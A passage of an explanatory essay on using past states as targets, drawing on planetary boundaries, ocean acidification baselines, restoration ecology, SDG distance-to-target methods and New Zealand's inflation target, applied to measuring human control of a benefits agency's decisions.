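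The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle simply turns status quo bias into a theory. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) points out that people who judge actions by their consequences can explain many of Cohen's examples without the principle, by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. Trial by jury might count as worth preserving under either view, but it is harder to see how a percentage of benefit claims could.

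Cohen's principle could still be a reason to protect the practice of having a fellow citizen judge claims, if that practice is valuable in itself. It would have been a reason to resist the decline while it was happening. By 2026 it is a better reason to keep the remaining 60 percent than to restore 90 percent, because people can preserve only what still exists, even if they regret what was lost.

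Nebel also discusses the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people living under domination may adjust their preferences to cope with it and, in extreme cases, come to prefer it. Nebel considers such preferences irrational because the domination gives people reason to want something else. So if citizens with very little influence said in 2040 that they were content, their answers would be weak evidence that they had enough influence.

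## When can a past state serve as a target?

A past state can serve as a target if people know what it was, can still reach it, have evidence that it worked, and can justify how far they may depart from it. Earth scientists have proposed limits for the whole planet based on its condition over the last 11,700 years, and ecologists restore damaged land by looking at what used to live there. In both fields, the historical record has supplied only part of the target.

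### How planetary boundaries work

In 2009, 29 scientists led by Johan Rockström proposed nine "planetary boundaries" that humanity should not cross. Each concerns a process that helps keep the Earth stable, such as the climate, the flow of fresh water or the chemistry of the ocean. *Planetary Health Check 2025* (Sakschewski, Caesar et al., 2025), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), defines a control variable as a measurable indicator of the process and the boundary as the value at which its safe range ends. A zone of increasing risk runs from the boundary to a high-risk line, and serious damage becomes more likely the further the control variable moves into that zone.

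One control variable for the climate is the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air, which was about 280 parts per million before the industrial revolution. The boundary is 350 and the high-risk line is 450. Thompson (2026) reports in *9 'boundaries' keep Earth livable. We've breached 7 of them* that the concentration has reached a record 426, about three quarters of the way across the zone of increasing risk. Thompson also quotes the Earth systems scientist Katherine Richardson, who compares crossing a boundary to having high blood pressure, which makes a heart attack more likely but not certain.

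The scientists who set the planetary boundaries took the Holocene, the epoch that began about 11,700 years ago, as the safe state. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, quotes PIK's description of a relatively warm planet with fairly predictable weather, where water and nutrient cycles supported farming. People developed agriculture and cities under these conditions and have no comparable experience of any others. This is a better reason than status quo bias for preferring the Holocene. It still depends on the value judgement that people shouldn't risk the conditions their societies rely on, which few would dispute. It shows that complex societies can last in the Holocene, but not that the Holocene is the best possible state.

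Each boundary combines a past value with a margin, so none requires a return to Holocene values. The CO₂ boundary is 70 parts per million above the pre-industrial level. People once took almost no nitrogen from the air to make fertiliser, but the boundary allows 62 million tonnes a year. For soil moisture, the margin comes from the historical record. Soil was unusually wet or dry on a median of 9.8 percent of land in the baseline period, and the boundary is 12.4 percent, the upper limit of pre-industrial variation.

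*Planetary Health Check 2026* (Caesar, Rockström and colleagues, 2026), the latest assessment, published in September, reports that people have breached seven of the nine boundaries. Climate change, damage to living nature, nutrient flows and synthetic substances are in the high-risk zone. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in the zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their global boundaries.

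### One ocean reading, two verdicts

The ocean absorbs part of the CO₂ that people emit. The gas forms carbonic acid in seawater, which reduces the carbonate that corals, shellfish and some plankton need to build shells and skeletons. Scientists track this with the saturation state of aragonite, a form of calcium carbonate. Aragonite tends to dissolve when this value is below 1. The control variable is the average saturation state across the ocean's surface, and the boundary is 80 percent of its pre-industrial value.

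Earlier assessments used a pre-industrial value of 3.44, which gives a boundary of 0.8 × 3.44 = 2.75. The 2025 assessment used a revised value of 3.57, which gives 0.8 × 3.57 = 2.86. It put the current saturation state at 2.84, based on observations for 2024. The ocean is therefore on the safe side of the old boundary by 0.09 and on the wrong side of the new one by 0.02. A stricter margin would remove the disagreement:

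| Permitted fall | Boundary if the past value is 3.44 | Boundary if it is 3.57 | Verdict on 2.84 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.75 | 2.86 | Safe under the first, breached under the second |
| 15% | 2.92 | 3.03 | Breached under both |
| 10% | 3.10 | 3.21 | Breached under both |

OA-ICC's *Inaugural Planetary Health Check finds ocean acidification on the brink* (2024) reported that the ocean was still just inside its boundary, although Caesar thought a crossing would be very hard to prevent. A year later PIK announced that the ocean had crossed it. The saturation state falls by only about 0.1 per decade, so revising the past value did as much to change the finding as another ten years of acidification would have. The old boundary of 2.75 is now the high-risk line.

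Findlay, Feely and colleagues (2025), in *Ocean Acidification*, traced the two past values. The original 3.44 had no reference but matches conditions in about 1850, while 3.57 matches those in 1750. Between 1750 and 1850, the CO₂ recorded in ice cores rose from about 276 to 289 parts per million. The scientists who analysed the ice had warned in 1996 that natural variation made it "inappropriate to refer to a single preindustrial CO2 level". Findlay and colleagues chose 3.57 as a precaution where they needed one number.

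The current value is uncertain too. Findlay and colleagues cite a recent estimate of 2.90 ± 0.06, which would put the ocean on the safe side of even the stricter boundary. When they compared 1750 with 2020 and allowed for errors in both values, they found a fall of 17.3% ± 5.0%, against a boundary of 20% ± 5.3%. They concluded that the ocean had entered the boundary's range of uncertainty by 2020, which is a more accurate description than "safe" or "breached".

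### Which parts did scientists choose?

The 2009 group limited the fall to 20 percent to keep polar surface water above a saturation state of 1 and to keep most warm-water coral reefs in adequate conditions, which means a saturation state of about 3.5. Findlay's team checked whether this boundary achieves either aim.

On average, the ocean acidification boundary does keep aragonite saturation in the polar oceans above 1. But about 21 percent of Arctic surface water is now below that level, and models suggest that about 5 percent already was in pre-industrial times, so even a full return to the past would not protect every patch of polar water. Reefs are also worse off than the group that set the boundary intended. Average saturation in the tropical Pacific, Atlantic and Indian Oceans has fallen below 3.5, although none of the three has reached the boundary of a 20 percent loss. Findlay and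 Feely (2026), in *Revisiting the ocean acidification planetary boundary*, calculate that protecting all warm-water reefs would require a boundary of 85 percent of the pre-industrial level.

The acceptable fall depends heavily on which animals people want to protect, and from what:

| Aim | Largest acceptable fall in average saturation |
|---|---|
| Protect polar sea snails from mild shell damage | 13% ± 16 |
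| Keep warm-water reefs out of marginal conditions | 15% ± 9 |
| Protect polar sea snails from severe shell damage | 31% ± 12 |
| Keep coastal oysters and mussels out of marginal conditions | 51% ± 14 |

Findlay and colleagues propose a limit of 10 percent, which the whole surface ocean had passed by 2000. They support this limit with evidence on shells and reefs, but the evidence doesn't determine how much damage to which animals is acceptable, and they admit that the safe share of corrosive Arctic water is "still subjective".

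Scientists measured the CO₂ in the ice, the chemistry of today's ocean and the effects on shells. They calculated the pre-industrial saturation state with models, because nobody measured it in 1750. They chose the starting year, the margin and a single global average for surface water. That average doesn't show how much the loss varies by region. The Arctic has lost 26 percent of its saturation and the central Atlantic 16 percent. PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026) calls the boundaries "scientifically defined guardrails", a phrase that doesn't distinguish the measurements from the choices.

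Scientists are still revising both. Findlay and Feely call the single boundary value "somewhat arbitrary" and suggest a limit based on natural variability, with acidity itself as the control variable. In *Ocean Acidification in the Planetary Boundaries Framework* (2026), Mathesius and Caesar at PIK are re-examining the earlier assumptions and considering deeper water and regional differences.

Such revisions make it hard to compare one edition with the next. The 2025 assessment estimated that 59 percent of the world's original forest remained, against a boundary of 75 percent. Globaïa's *A Living Field Guide* (2026), a companion to the latest assessment, gives 64 percent against a boundary of 78, even though it describes forests as still shrinking. The five-point rise must come from a change in data or method. The ocean reading also rose slightly, from 2.84 to 2.85, although acidification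 continues. The European Space Agency's web page *poster ocean acidification in the planetary boundaries framework* mentions new datasets for the 2026 assessment, which probably explain the difference.

### Are the boundaries arbitrary?

Biermann and Kim (2020), in *The Boundaries of the Planetary Boundary Framework*, review a decade of criticism. Nearly all of the original 29 scientists came from the natural sciences, and they did not systematically consult governments or civil society. The scientists acknowledged in 2009 that choosing a safe distance from danger involves "normative judgments of how societies choose to deal with risk and uncertainty". Biermann and Kim object that this admission did not change the process, and the experts still chose the distances themselves. Some later proposals would give the public a say.

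Other critics called the values arbitrary because some of the processes, including land use and fresh water, have shown little evidence of a global threshold. Without a threshold, it is unclear what the boundary is supposed to keep people away from. The ecologist José Montoya and colleagues argued that no evidence supported the boundaries and that they "promote pernicious policies". The journal *Nature*, which published the original proposal, warned that politicians might use a boundary to excuse damage up to the limit.

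Rockström and colleagues replied that such critics confuse boundaries with tipping points, at which a system shifts abruptly into another state. The framework's 2015 update states that a boundary differs from a global threshold, and that some of the processes may have no such threshold. It also says that the framework "does not dictate how societies should develop", because political decisions must consider matters such as fairness. The update presents the boundary values as open to revision.

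This is a good answer to the charge that the scientists invented tipping points. It doesn't answer Biermann and Kim, because without a tipping point the boundary depends even more on someone's judgement of how much risk is too much. But that judgement matters most when a reading is close to the boundary, as in the ocean. It matters less for nitrogen, because farming now fixes about 165 million tonnes a year, against a boundary of 62 million and a high-risk line of 82 million. Farming would still exceed the boundary if it were set twice as high.

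### Restoring the old species or the old processes

Ecologists face a similar choice when they restore damaged land. Some aim for historical fidelity, which means bringing back the species and structure a place used to have. Others prefer functional targets, which call for processes such as flooding, pollination or the spread of seeds. These processes should keep the place healthy under present conditions, even if different species carry them out.

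*Ecological Restoration in the Light of Ecological History* (Jackson and Hobbs, 2009) explains why historical fidelity often fails. People had altered many ecosystems long before the date that restorers treat as natural, and the climate was always changing, so any past state is one moment in a long series of changes. Many past states will also be impossible to sustain as the climate continues to change. Jackson and Hobbs recommended restoring historical ecosystems where they can still survive, and elsewhere preparing to guide new ones that provide useful goods and services.

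Historical knowledge is useful even when nobody is trying to copy the past. In *The changing role of history in restoration ecology* (2014), Higgs, Falk and colleagues argued that it helps restorers interpret what they find, recognise what earlier conditions left behind and see their options. A forester who knows that fires used to pass through a wood every decade can understand why it is now so dense, even if they don't want to recreate the wood of 1850.

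The Society for Ecological Restoration, an international body of practitioners, applies a similar idea in its 2019 *International Principles and Standards for the Practice of Ecological Restoration*. The standards call for a "reference model", which describes the condition the site would be in today if nobody had degraded it, allowing for changes such as a warmer climate. The model covers physical conditions, species, structure, ecological processes, exchanges with the surroundings and the absence of threats. Restorers base it on several comparable sites and on historical records. Because the model is a counterfactual, it can differ considerably from anything that existed in the past.

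Some ecologists would start from the processes a site lacks. Perino, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Rewilding complex ecosystems*, proposed restoring complex food webs, natural disturbances such as floods, and the ability of plants and animals to spread. The EU's Nature Restoration Regulation (2024) uses both past states and processes. It requires governments to consider the past distribution of a habitat when they decide how much of it there should be, but it also aims to make at least 25,000 kilometres of river free-flowing by 2030. The river target restores a process, the free movement of water, sediment and wildlife, without specifying which fish should be there.

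On Île aux Aigrettes, a small island off Mauritius, the two approaches conflict. Giant tortoises probably once ate the large fruits of the island's ebony trees and spread the seeds. People drove the native tortoises to extinction and cut down much of the ebony. Most seeds from the surviving trees fell beneath them, so the ebony did not return to the cleared areas. A manager who wanted only the island's original species could not have brought back tortoises to spread the seeds, because the native ones were extinct.

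Conservationists brought in giant tortoises from Aldabra, an atoll in the Seychelles. Griffiths, Hansen and colleagues (2011), in *Resurrecting Extinct Interactions with Extant Substitutes*, found that the tortoises ate the ebony's fruit and spread large numbers of its seeds. The seeds germinated better after passing through a tortoise, and new seedlings became established across the island. The project made the island's list of species less faithful to the past in order to restore the seed dispersal that the ebony needed. The experiment was fairly cautious, since people can find and remove giant tortoises that cause trouble, whereas an introduced insect would be a much riskier substitute.

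### Does past human control meet the conditions?

Past human control can serve as a target only if someone knows how much there was. The benefits agency has a figure for 2016, but its choice of year could determine the result, as it did for the ocean. Suppose older files showed that officials judged only 75 percent of claims in 2012, when the agency was short of staff. A rule that allowed a fall of one fifth would set the target at 72 percent if it started from 2016 and at 60 percent if it started from 2012. Officials now judge 60 percent of claims, which is 12 points below the first target and equal to the second.

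A past state is harder to use as a target for a whole society. Air trapped in old ice preserves a record of CO₂, but there is no comparable record of human influence.

Following the society's reference model, the agency could instead estimate how many of today's claims officials would judge if it had never bought the software. It could base the estimate on offices that don't use the software. But people may not accept the result as a target, because they disagree about whether the software degraded the agency, whereas restorers usually agree that the logging or pollution degraded the site.

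A past state must also still be reachable. In the projections Findlay and colleagues examined, only the lowest-emissions path keeps even part of the ocean surface within the 20 percent boundary this century. Their stricter limit of 10 percent may correctly mark where the danger begins, but nobody can meet it soon. The agency could still get back to 90 percent, at a cost. Returning to an economy that can't function without human labour would be much harder, because firms and governments would have to give up AI that their rivals kept.

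A functional target might be easier to reach. The agency could promise that a person with the power to change the decision will hear every disputed refusal within a month. Based on Kulveit and colleagues' argument, the agency might also try to restore the pressure that officials used to put on ministers. An independent appeals panel might take over that role, much as the Aldabra tortoises took over the role of the extinct ones. To know whether this worked, the agency would have to check that the panel overturned wrongful refusals and that ministers changed bad rules in response.

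The Holocene has a record of more than eleven thousand years by which to judge whether it worked. The agency's 90 percent has no such record, and Michigan's experience shows that staff can be involved in a decision and still get it wrong. Human control of whole societies has a much longer history, because people ran every state and economy in which civilisation developed. But that history includes wars and avoidable famines, and for most of it a few people held most of the power. In most countries, women could not vote until the twentieth century. A high overall level of human influence can hide how little most people have, just as the global ocean average hides the losses in the Arctic. The record is a good reason to keep people in control, but not to copy how any earlier society divided that control.

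The margin is the weakest part of the case. Ocean scientists know roughly when reefs and shells begin to be damaged. The agency has no such estimate, although it could make one by comparing offices where officials judge different shares of claims and counting the wrongful refusals each office fails to catch. The threshold would probably vary by type of claim, as it does by type of animal.

Until it has such evidence, the agency could copy the approach used for soil moisture and look at how much the share varied before the software arrived. If it ranged from 84 to 94 percent across offices, 60 percent is far outside the normal range. That would justify an investigation, but it would not show that claimants are worse off.

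## How is distance to a target calculated?

The benefits agency is 20 percentage points short of an 80 percent target. That raw gap may be enough on its own, but comparing it with the appeals backlog, which the agency counts in weeks, requires a common unit. The choice of unit can determine which problem looks bigger.

The largest exercise of this kind concerns the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), which all members of the United Nations adopted in 2015. The 17 goals cover subjects from poverty to oceans and contain 169 targets, most of them due by 2030. The OECD's *Measuring Distance to the SDG Targets 2019* (2019) covers the organisation's 36 member countries, most of them rich. The Sustainable Development Solutions Network, which links universities and research centres, ranks countries each year in its SDG Index, and the Sustainable Development Report's *Methodology* (2026) explains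 how. Both methods involve choosing indicators, setting an end value for each, and putting countries' gaps from those values on a common scale.

### Choosing the indicators

The UN's official list has 244 indicators for the goals. The OECD kept those with data for at least 20 of its members, including at least one outside the EU. That left 132 indicators covering 105 of the 169 targets. Thirty-two of these indicators were substitutes for something that had not been measured well enough.

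The OECD had to use some judgement even with official data. One indicator measures the share of people who have had every vaccine in their national programme, but the UN database had only a separate figure for each vaccine. The OECD used the lowest of these figures for each country. If 90 percent of children have had one vaccine and 80 percent another, at most 80 percent can have had both, and the true share may be lower. The measured distance to the target is therefore the smallest that fits the data.

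An indicator can also count what happens to a country as part of its performance. Social Watch's *BS/SDG Index*, a critique from an international network of citizens' groups, points out that the SDG Index included victims of climate-related disasters in its measure of climate performance. The Philippines has low emissions but received a mediocre climate rating because storms and floods had hurt so many of its people.

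### Where end values come from

The text of the SDGs gives a number for fewer than half of the OECD's indicators, so the OECD had to find the rest elsewhere:

| Source of the end value | Indicators | Example |
|---|---|---|
| SDG text, fixed value | 47 | Fewer than 70 maternal deaths per 100,000 live births |
| SDG text, relative to the starting position | 5 | Halve the share of people in poverty |
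| Other agreements or expert opinion, fixed value | 19 | Less than 10 micrograms of fine particles per cubic metre of air |
| Other agreements or expert opinion, relative to the starting position | 2 | Double the share of renewable energy |
| Level reached by the top tenth of OECD countries in 2010 | 36 | Recycling of municipal waste |
| No end value | 23 | Labour's share of GDP |

The last group contains indicators for which neither a higher nor a lower value is clearly better. Thirteen of them measure aid to particular sectors, such as medical research. Donors have a target for total aid, 0.7 percent of national income, but the best way to divide it depends on the donor and the recipient. Labour's share of GDP is in this group because no single value would suit every country. The OECD published the figures for these indicators, including a median labour share of 47.6 percent, without calculating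 a distance. Anyone measuring human influence could also report figures without a distance where people disagree about whether more of something is better.

Past values affect the targets for 43 of the 109 indicators that have an end value. Seven of these targets depend on each country's starting position, and 36 depend on what the best performers had achieved by 2010.

A relative target is lower for an agency that started from a worse position, so two agencies in the same condition today can be different distances from their targets. Suppose parliament told a benefits agency to halve the share of claims that nobody judged independently, measured from its 2016 level. If officials independently judged 90 percent of claims that year, the unjudged share would have to fall from 10 percent to 5, so the target would be 95 percent. If they judged only 40 percent, the unjudged share would have to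 fall from 60 percent to 30, so the target would be 70 percent. An agency at 60 percent today would be 35 points short in the first case and 10 in the second.

A best-performer target avoids this problem because it is the same for everyone, and at least some places have already reached it. But it still judges countries by what other countries have done, and the best performers may not be good enough. If every benefits agency had handed most of its decisions to software, staff at the top tenth of agencies might judge only 50 percent of claims. The OECD at least fixed its comparison year at 2010. If it had recalculated the top tenth every year, a general decline would have lowered the target.

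The SDG Index uses a different order of preference. According to the Sustainable Development Report, it uses a number from the SDGs if there is one, then universal access or zero deprivation, then a science-based target, and finally the average of the five best performers. *The SDG Index and Dashboards* (Fuller, Iablonovski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Palma ratio, which compares the income of the richest tenth with that of the poorest 40 percent and has a target of 1. This is a best-performer target, but unlike most of them it comes with a reason. Its source, a 2014 article, called a ratio of 1 an ideal reached in only a few countries and noted that Scandinavian countries at or below it seemed to escape the harms of extreme inequality.

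These choices can reverse the result. In 2019 the OECD found that climate was one of the three goals its members were closest to reaching. The SDG Index sets its upper limit for carbon dioxide at zero emissions, and its 2026 edition finds that even the top three countries, Finland, Sweden and Denmark, face significant challenges on climate. The two assessments also use different indicators and dates, but even without those differences, a country that has cut its emissions by a third can be close to meeting a modest target and still be far from zero.

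### Two ways to put gaps on one scale

The OECD divides each gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely countries' values spread around their average. Where a higher value is better, the distance is

*d* = (*t* − *x*) / *s*,

where *t* is the target, *x* the current value and *s* the standard deviation among OECD countries in the latest year. The units cancel out, so a gap in deaths and a gap in micrograms both become a number of standard deviations.

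The agency at 60 percent, with a target of 80, needs figures from similar agencies to use this formula. If their standard deviation is 10 points, its distance is 20 / 10 = 2.0, and if it is 20 points, the distance is 1.0. The OECD reasons that a wide spread suggests more room to improve, so a given gap should be easier to close. This is sensible if the spread comes from agencies that have found better ways of working. But the spread would also widen if several agencies stopped using human judgement, and the agency at 60 percent would then appear closer to its target without having changed anything.

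The SDG Index instead gives each country a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (*x* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

where *f* is a floor near the bottom of the range. The Sustainable Development Report puts the floor at the 2.5th percentile, which is worse than the values of about 97 percent of countries would suggest at first sight, because a single very poor performer could otherwise stretch the scale for everyone. With a floor of 20 percent, the agency scores 100 × 40 / 60 = 67. With a floor of 40 percent, it scores 100 × 20 / 40 = 50. A reader who sees only "67" might think the agency had achieved two thirds of its target, although 60 is three quarters of 80. The score means that the agency has covered two thirds of the distance from the floor to the target.

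Both formulas therefore make a country's score depend on other countries' performance, even when the target is fixed. If the lowest-performing countries do worse, the other countries' scores can improve, because the standard deviation widens or the floor drops. A public body that wants a stable measure of human control could choose the floor or the standard deviation once, publish it, and keep it fixed. It could also report the raw gap of 20 points next to the score.

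Extreme values are a particular concern when distance is measured in standard deviations. The OECD tested their effect using the number of people who need treatment for neglected tropical diseases. Mexico had 1,300 cases per 100,000 people, while 90 percent of OECD members had fewer than 2.6. Removing Mexico raised the distance by more than 0.1 for only three countries. This is reassuring, but the effect was small partly because most members had already reached the target, and a distance of zero stays at zero whatever the unit.

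### Why the ranking changes

On a single indicator, neither formula ranks a country further from the target above a closer one. When several indicators are averaged, the scale can change the ranking because it determines how much a point on each indicator counts.

Suppose a second agency judges 70 percent of its claims independently, against the first agency's 60, but hears only 75 percent of appeals within a month, against the first agency's 90. The targets are 80 percent for claims and 100 percent for appeals. For appeals, keep the standard deviation at 20 points and the floor at 20 percent, and change only the scale for claims:

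| Scale used for claims | First agency | Second agency | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of 10 points | distance 1.25 | distance 1.13 | Second |
| Standard deviation of 20 points | distance 0.75 | distance 0.88 | First |
| Floor of 40% | score 69 | score 72 | Second |
| Floor of 20% | score 77 | score 76 | First |

Neither agency changed its work. A larger standard deviation or a lower floor makes each percentage point of claims count for less, so the first agency's better record on appeals determines the result.

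Real rankings are sensitive to such choices too. *Measuring sustainable development goals performance* (Miola and Schiltz, 2019) applied the three most prominent methods to the 28 countries then in the EU and concluded that a country's relative position "depends almost entirely on the chosen method and indicators". The Sustainable Development Report advises readers to ignore differences of two or three places and says that ten places may be meaningful. But in the 2026 ranking by Fuller and colleagues, only 0.8 points separate Estonia in 12th place (81.8) from Japan in 20th (81.0).

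### Can one goal make up for another?

The SDG Index averages a country's indicators within each goal, then averages the 17 goals with equal weight. The Sustainable Development Report calls equal weighting a "normative assumption", made because experts could not agree which goals mattered more and governments had committed to all of them. Indicators are still weighted unequally, since each one counts for more in a goal that has fewer of them.

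An average also lets success on one goal offset failure on another. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre examined the index in Papadimitriou, Neves and Becker (2019), *JRC Statistical Audit of the Sustainable Development Goals Index and Dashboards*. According to a passage of the audit quoted by Social Watch, the five leading countries were near the bottom on responsible consumption and on climate. According to a longer extract on the blog of VENRO, an association of German aid organisations, Sweden ranked first overall but 138th on responsible consumption.

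The anthropologist Jason Hickel has criticised the index's weighting, among other things. *Response*, a reply on the website of the economist Jeffrey Sachs, one of the people behind the index, cites the method's peer review and the audit's support for the robustness of the rankings. It adds that a poor result on any environmental measure "enters fully into the score". That is true, but the objection stands because, with 17 equally weighted goals, a country that scores zero on climate and 100 on everything else still averages 94. A test of statistical robustness can't settle whether the other goals can compensate for a ruined climate, and the acceptability of that score depends on whether they can.

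One alternative is to require a minimum score on the goals that nothing else can replace. *The Unsustainable Development Index* proposes minimum scores of 80 for responsible consumption and 95 for climate. It derives them from per-person limits on resource use and emissions from consumption, including a limit of about 2 tonnes of greenhouse gases. The Sustainable Development Report, which ranks countries by the SDG Index, partly addresses the problem by also giving each country a colour for each goal, based only on its two worst indicators for that goal. The goal is green only if both indicators are green, and red only if both are red.

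An overall score for human control could likewise include a minimum for disputed refusals, so that a good score on routine renewals couldn't offset a low one on disputed refusals.

### Missing data and results beyond the target

Gaps in the data can change the result as much as the formula does. The OECD had an indicator with a clear direction for only 87 of the 169 targets. To see how much this mattered, it recalculated the distance for each goal twice, first assuming that every missing indicator had reached its target and then that every one was three standard deviations away. For some goals, the two results were so far apart that the order of the goals "could change dramatically" if the data existed.

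The SDG Index generally does not estimate missing values. The Sustainable Development Report excludes countries that lack data for more than 20 percent of the indicators, or 25 percent if they were in an earlier edition. Leaving these countries out tends to make the average look too good. Fuller and colleagues say that many of the countries missing from their comparison of progress over time face major problems or are losing ground, often because of conflict. An index of human control could have the same bias, because an agency that no longer checks its software's decisions may not keep records of how many it checks.

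The calculation also needs a rule for results beyond the target. The OECD sets the distance to zero when a country does better than its target, and the SDG Index caps scores at 100. Without such a rule, exceptionally few maternal deaths could offset a high rate of obesity in a country's overall score.

The rule has two drawbacks when used to measure human control. If the agency's share fell from 95 percent to 82 against a target of 80, the distance would stay at zero and would not show the decline. The rule also assumes that exceeding the target does no harm, which is reasonable when the target is a minimum but not when there can also be too much human judgement. A target range, such as 75 to 90 percent, would give a distance above zero to any share below 75 or above 90.

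### Reporting the trend as well

A distance doesn't show whether a value is rising or falling, so the main SDG reports now publish a trend next to it. In 2019 the OECD did this with a rank correlation, which measures how consistently a value rises or falls over time. It runs from −1 for a steady fall to 1 for a steady rise. Productivity growth scored 0.73 in Turkey, −0.97 in Greece and −0.15 in Japan, where the score counted as no consistent trend. The correlation ignores the size of the change, so the benefits agency would score −1 whether it lost 3 points a year or a tenth of a point.

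The OECD's *The Short and Winding Road to 2030* (2022) therefore also assesses whether the recent pace is enough. Its main chart shows the distance to each target in an inner circle and the trend in an outer one. Members had, on average, met 10 of the 112 targets the report could assess and were close to 18 more. They were far from 21 and not on track for any of them. The two measures can differ. Members were not close to any of the targets on gender equality, but they were making progress towards that goal.

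The SDG Index puts an arrow beside each colour to show how a country's average growth since 2015 compares with the growth it would need to reach the goal by 2030. The Sustainable Development Report gives an orange arrow to a country that meets a target but has slipped since 2015, which would flag the agency's fall from 95 percent to 82. But the long average can hide a recent drop, so a country may still count as on track after a bad year. For the world as a whole, the index requires progress in both the long and the short term. This stricter rule would suit human control better because an agency can install new software in a month.

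Fuller and colleagues report that 16.5 percent of targets are on track worldwide and that none of the 17 goals will be met by 2030 at the current pace. Of 169 countries, Finland scores highest, at 87.4, and South Sudan lowest, at 39.9. Because indicators and methods change between editions, the researchers also recalculated earlier rankings using this year's. On that basis, China rose from 63rd in 2015 to 49th in 2025, while the United States fell from 40th to 45th. India is only 94th in the 2026 ranking but has climbed 18 places since 2015, so its distance alone would be misleading.

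The UN reaches a similar overall result by a different route. The United Nations' *Technical Note for Progress Assessment* (2026) describes a "trend to target" measure that uses the baseline and the target together:

*r* = (*p* − *b*) / (*t* − *b*).

Here *b* is the baseline, usually from 2015, *t* is the target for 2030, and *p* is the value the world would reach in 2030 if the average yearly percentage change continued. The ratio is the share of the required journey that the world would complete in time. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) gives the results for the 139 targets with enough information:

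| Ratio for a single data series | Label | Share of targets in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | On track or target met | 15% |
| 0.50 to 0.95 | Moderate progress | 21% |
| 0.10 to 0.50 | Marginal progress | 32% |
| 0 to 0.10 | Stagnation | 17% |
| Below 0 | Regression | 15% |

When a target has several data series, the United Nations averages their scores, and experts can adjust the result. For example, they lowered the grade for protecting the genetic diversity of crops and livestock from "on track" to "moderate progress" because the data on livestock breeds showed the world was still far from the goal. When there is no numerical target, an improvement of 2 percent a year counts as on track. This sets a pace of change without specifying how much change would be enough.

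If the benefits agency's figure had risen from 40 percent in 2016 to 60 percent in 2026, it would have grown by an average of about 4.1 percent a year. At that rate, it would reach 70.6 percent by 2030. Against a target of 80 percent, the ratio would be (70.6 − 40) / (80 − 40) = 0.76, or moderate progress. Without a target, the same growth would count as on track.

The formula gives the wrong result for the agency that fell from 90 percent to 60. At its current pace the agency would be at 51 percent in 2030, so the ratio would be (51 − 90) / (80 − 90) = 3.9. That counts as "on track", because the formula treats any fall from 90 as progress towards 80, even if the agency ends up below 80. The United Nations assigns the label by hand when the baseline equals the target, since the formula would then divide by zero. An agency that borrowed the formula would need a similar check whenever the baseline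 was better than the target. That could be the usual case for human control, because many targets would be minimum levels that people want to keep, and institutions may start well above them.

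## How did 2 percent become the world's inflation target?

Central banks in most rich countries try to keep inflation, the yearly rise in consumer prices, at about 2 percent. The number grew out of a New Zealand politician's remark on television in 1988, and economists supplied most of the arguments for it later. The 2 percent target still changed how people set wages and prices, so a target can be useful even if nobody can prove it is exactly right.

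### A remark on television

New Zealand's inflation had mostly been between 10 and 15 percent since the early 1970s. In *Practical Experiences in Reducing Inflation*, Brash (2013), who ran the country's Reserve Bank from 1988 to 2002, partly blames politicians. He recalls that the bank repeatedly asked for tighter policy in 1981, but the finance minister was facing an election and didn't want to risk losing it. A new government in 1984 told the bank to concentrate on inflation. The rate fell from 18.9 percent in the year to June 1987, when a new sales tax had pushed prices up, to 9 percent in the year to March 1988.

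This was a success compared with the past, but the finance minister, Roger Douglas, worried that the public would now expect the government to settle for 5 to 7 percent. According to Quartz, a news site, a television interviewer asked him whether the government was satisfied with the lower rate. Douglas said no, and that he wanted "around 0, or 0 to 1 percent". In *Inflation targeting*, a 1999 Reserve Bank speech, Sherwin says that his answer surprised the bank as much as everyone else.

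Officials then had to turn the remark into a target. Price indices tend to overstate inflation, partly because they miss some improvements in quality. Quartz reports that Brash's team estimated the error at about 0.75 percentage points and rounded it up to 1. Works in Progress' *How one Kiwi tamed inflation* (2025) explains that the bank added this point to the top of Douglas's range to get 0 to 2 percent. In Brash's account, the bank instead started from 1 percent, the inflation the index would show if prices were truly stable, and allowed a point on either side because it couldn't control inflation precisely. Brash had proposed March 1993 as the deadline, but the minister preferred the end of 1992 because he liked the sound of "0 to 2 by '92".

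The Reserve Bank Act of December 1989 made stable prices the only objective of monetary policy. The minister and the governor had to agree publicly on a numerical target, and the governor could then choose how to achieve it. Governors had to explain their decisions at least every six months and could lose their job if they failed. Parliament passed the law without a dissenting vote, although 10 of the 23 submissions to its committee raised concerns about the single objective.

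Inflation fell below 2 percent by December 1991, two years before the deadline, which a new agreement had extended. Unemployment rose from 6.4 percent in 1988 to 11 percent over the same period. Works in Progress notes that the 1987 stock market crash and the government's other reforms probably contributed. But the bank met the target through tight monetary policy, and some people lost their jobs as a result. Reuters' *The mouse that roared* reports that 13 protesters were arrested at the bank in 1994 after demanding that it let inflation rise.

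### How a number changes behaviour

Inflation depends partly on what people expect it to be. If workers expect prices to rise by 7 percent, they ask for at least 7 percent more pay. Employers who expect their competitors to raise prices too can agree and raise their own. Inflation is then near 7 percent largely because everyone planned for it. A central bank can break the pattern by raising interest rates until firms sell less and hire fewer people. If workers and employers already expect 2 percent, they can agree on smaller pay increases, and the bank doesn't have to cause as much unemployment.

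A target can change the behavior of people who dislike it if they believe the central bank will pursue it. In October 1990 Ken Douglas, the head of New Zealand's Council of Trade Unions, wrote in a newspaper that the bank's objective was undesirably narrow. He also argued that, as long as the bank pursued it, unions would have to ask for less or see unemployment rise. He then campaigned for moderate wage settlements.

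Financial markets responded too. In *Inflation targeting 14 years on*, Brash describes what the bank's staff called "open mouth operations". When the bank said conditions were too loose for the target, traders usually raised interest rates themselves, and the bank left its formal instrument unchanged for years at a time. This worked because traders knew the bank could make them lose money if they ignored it.

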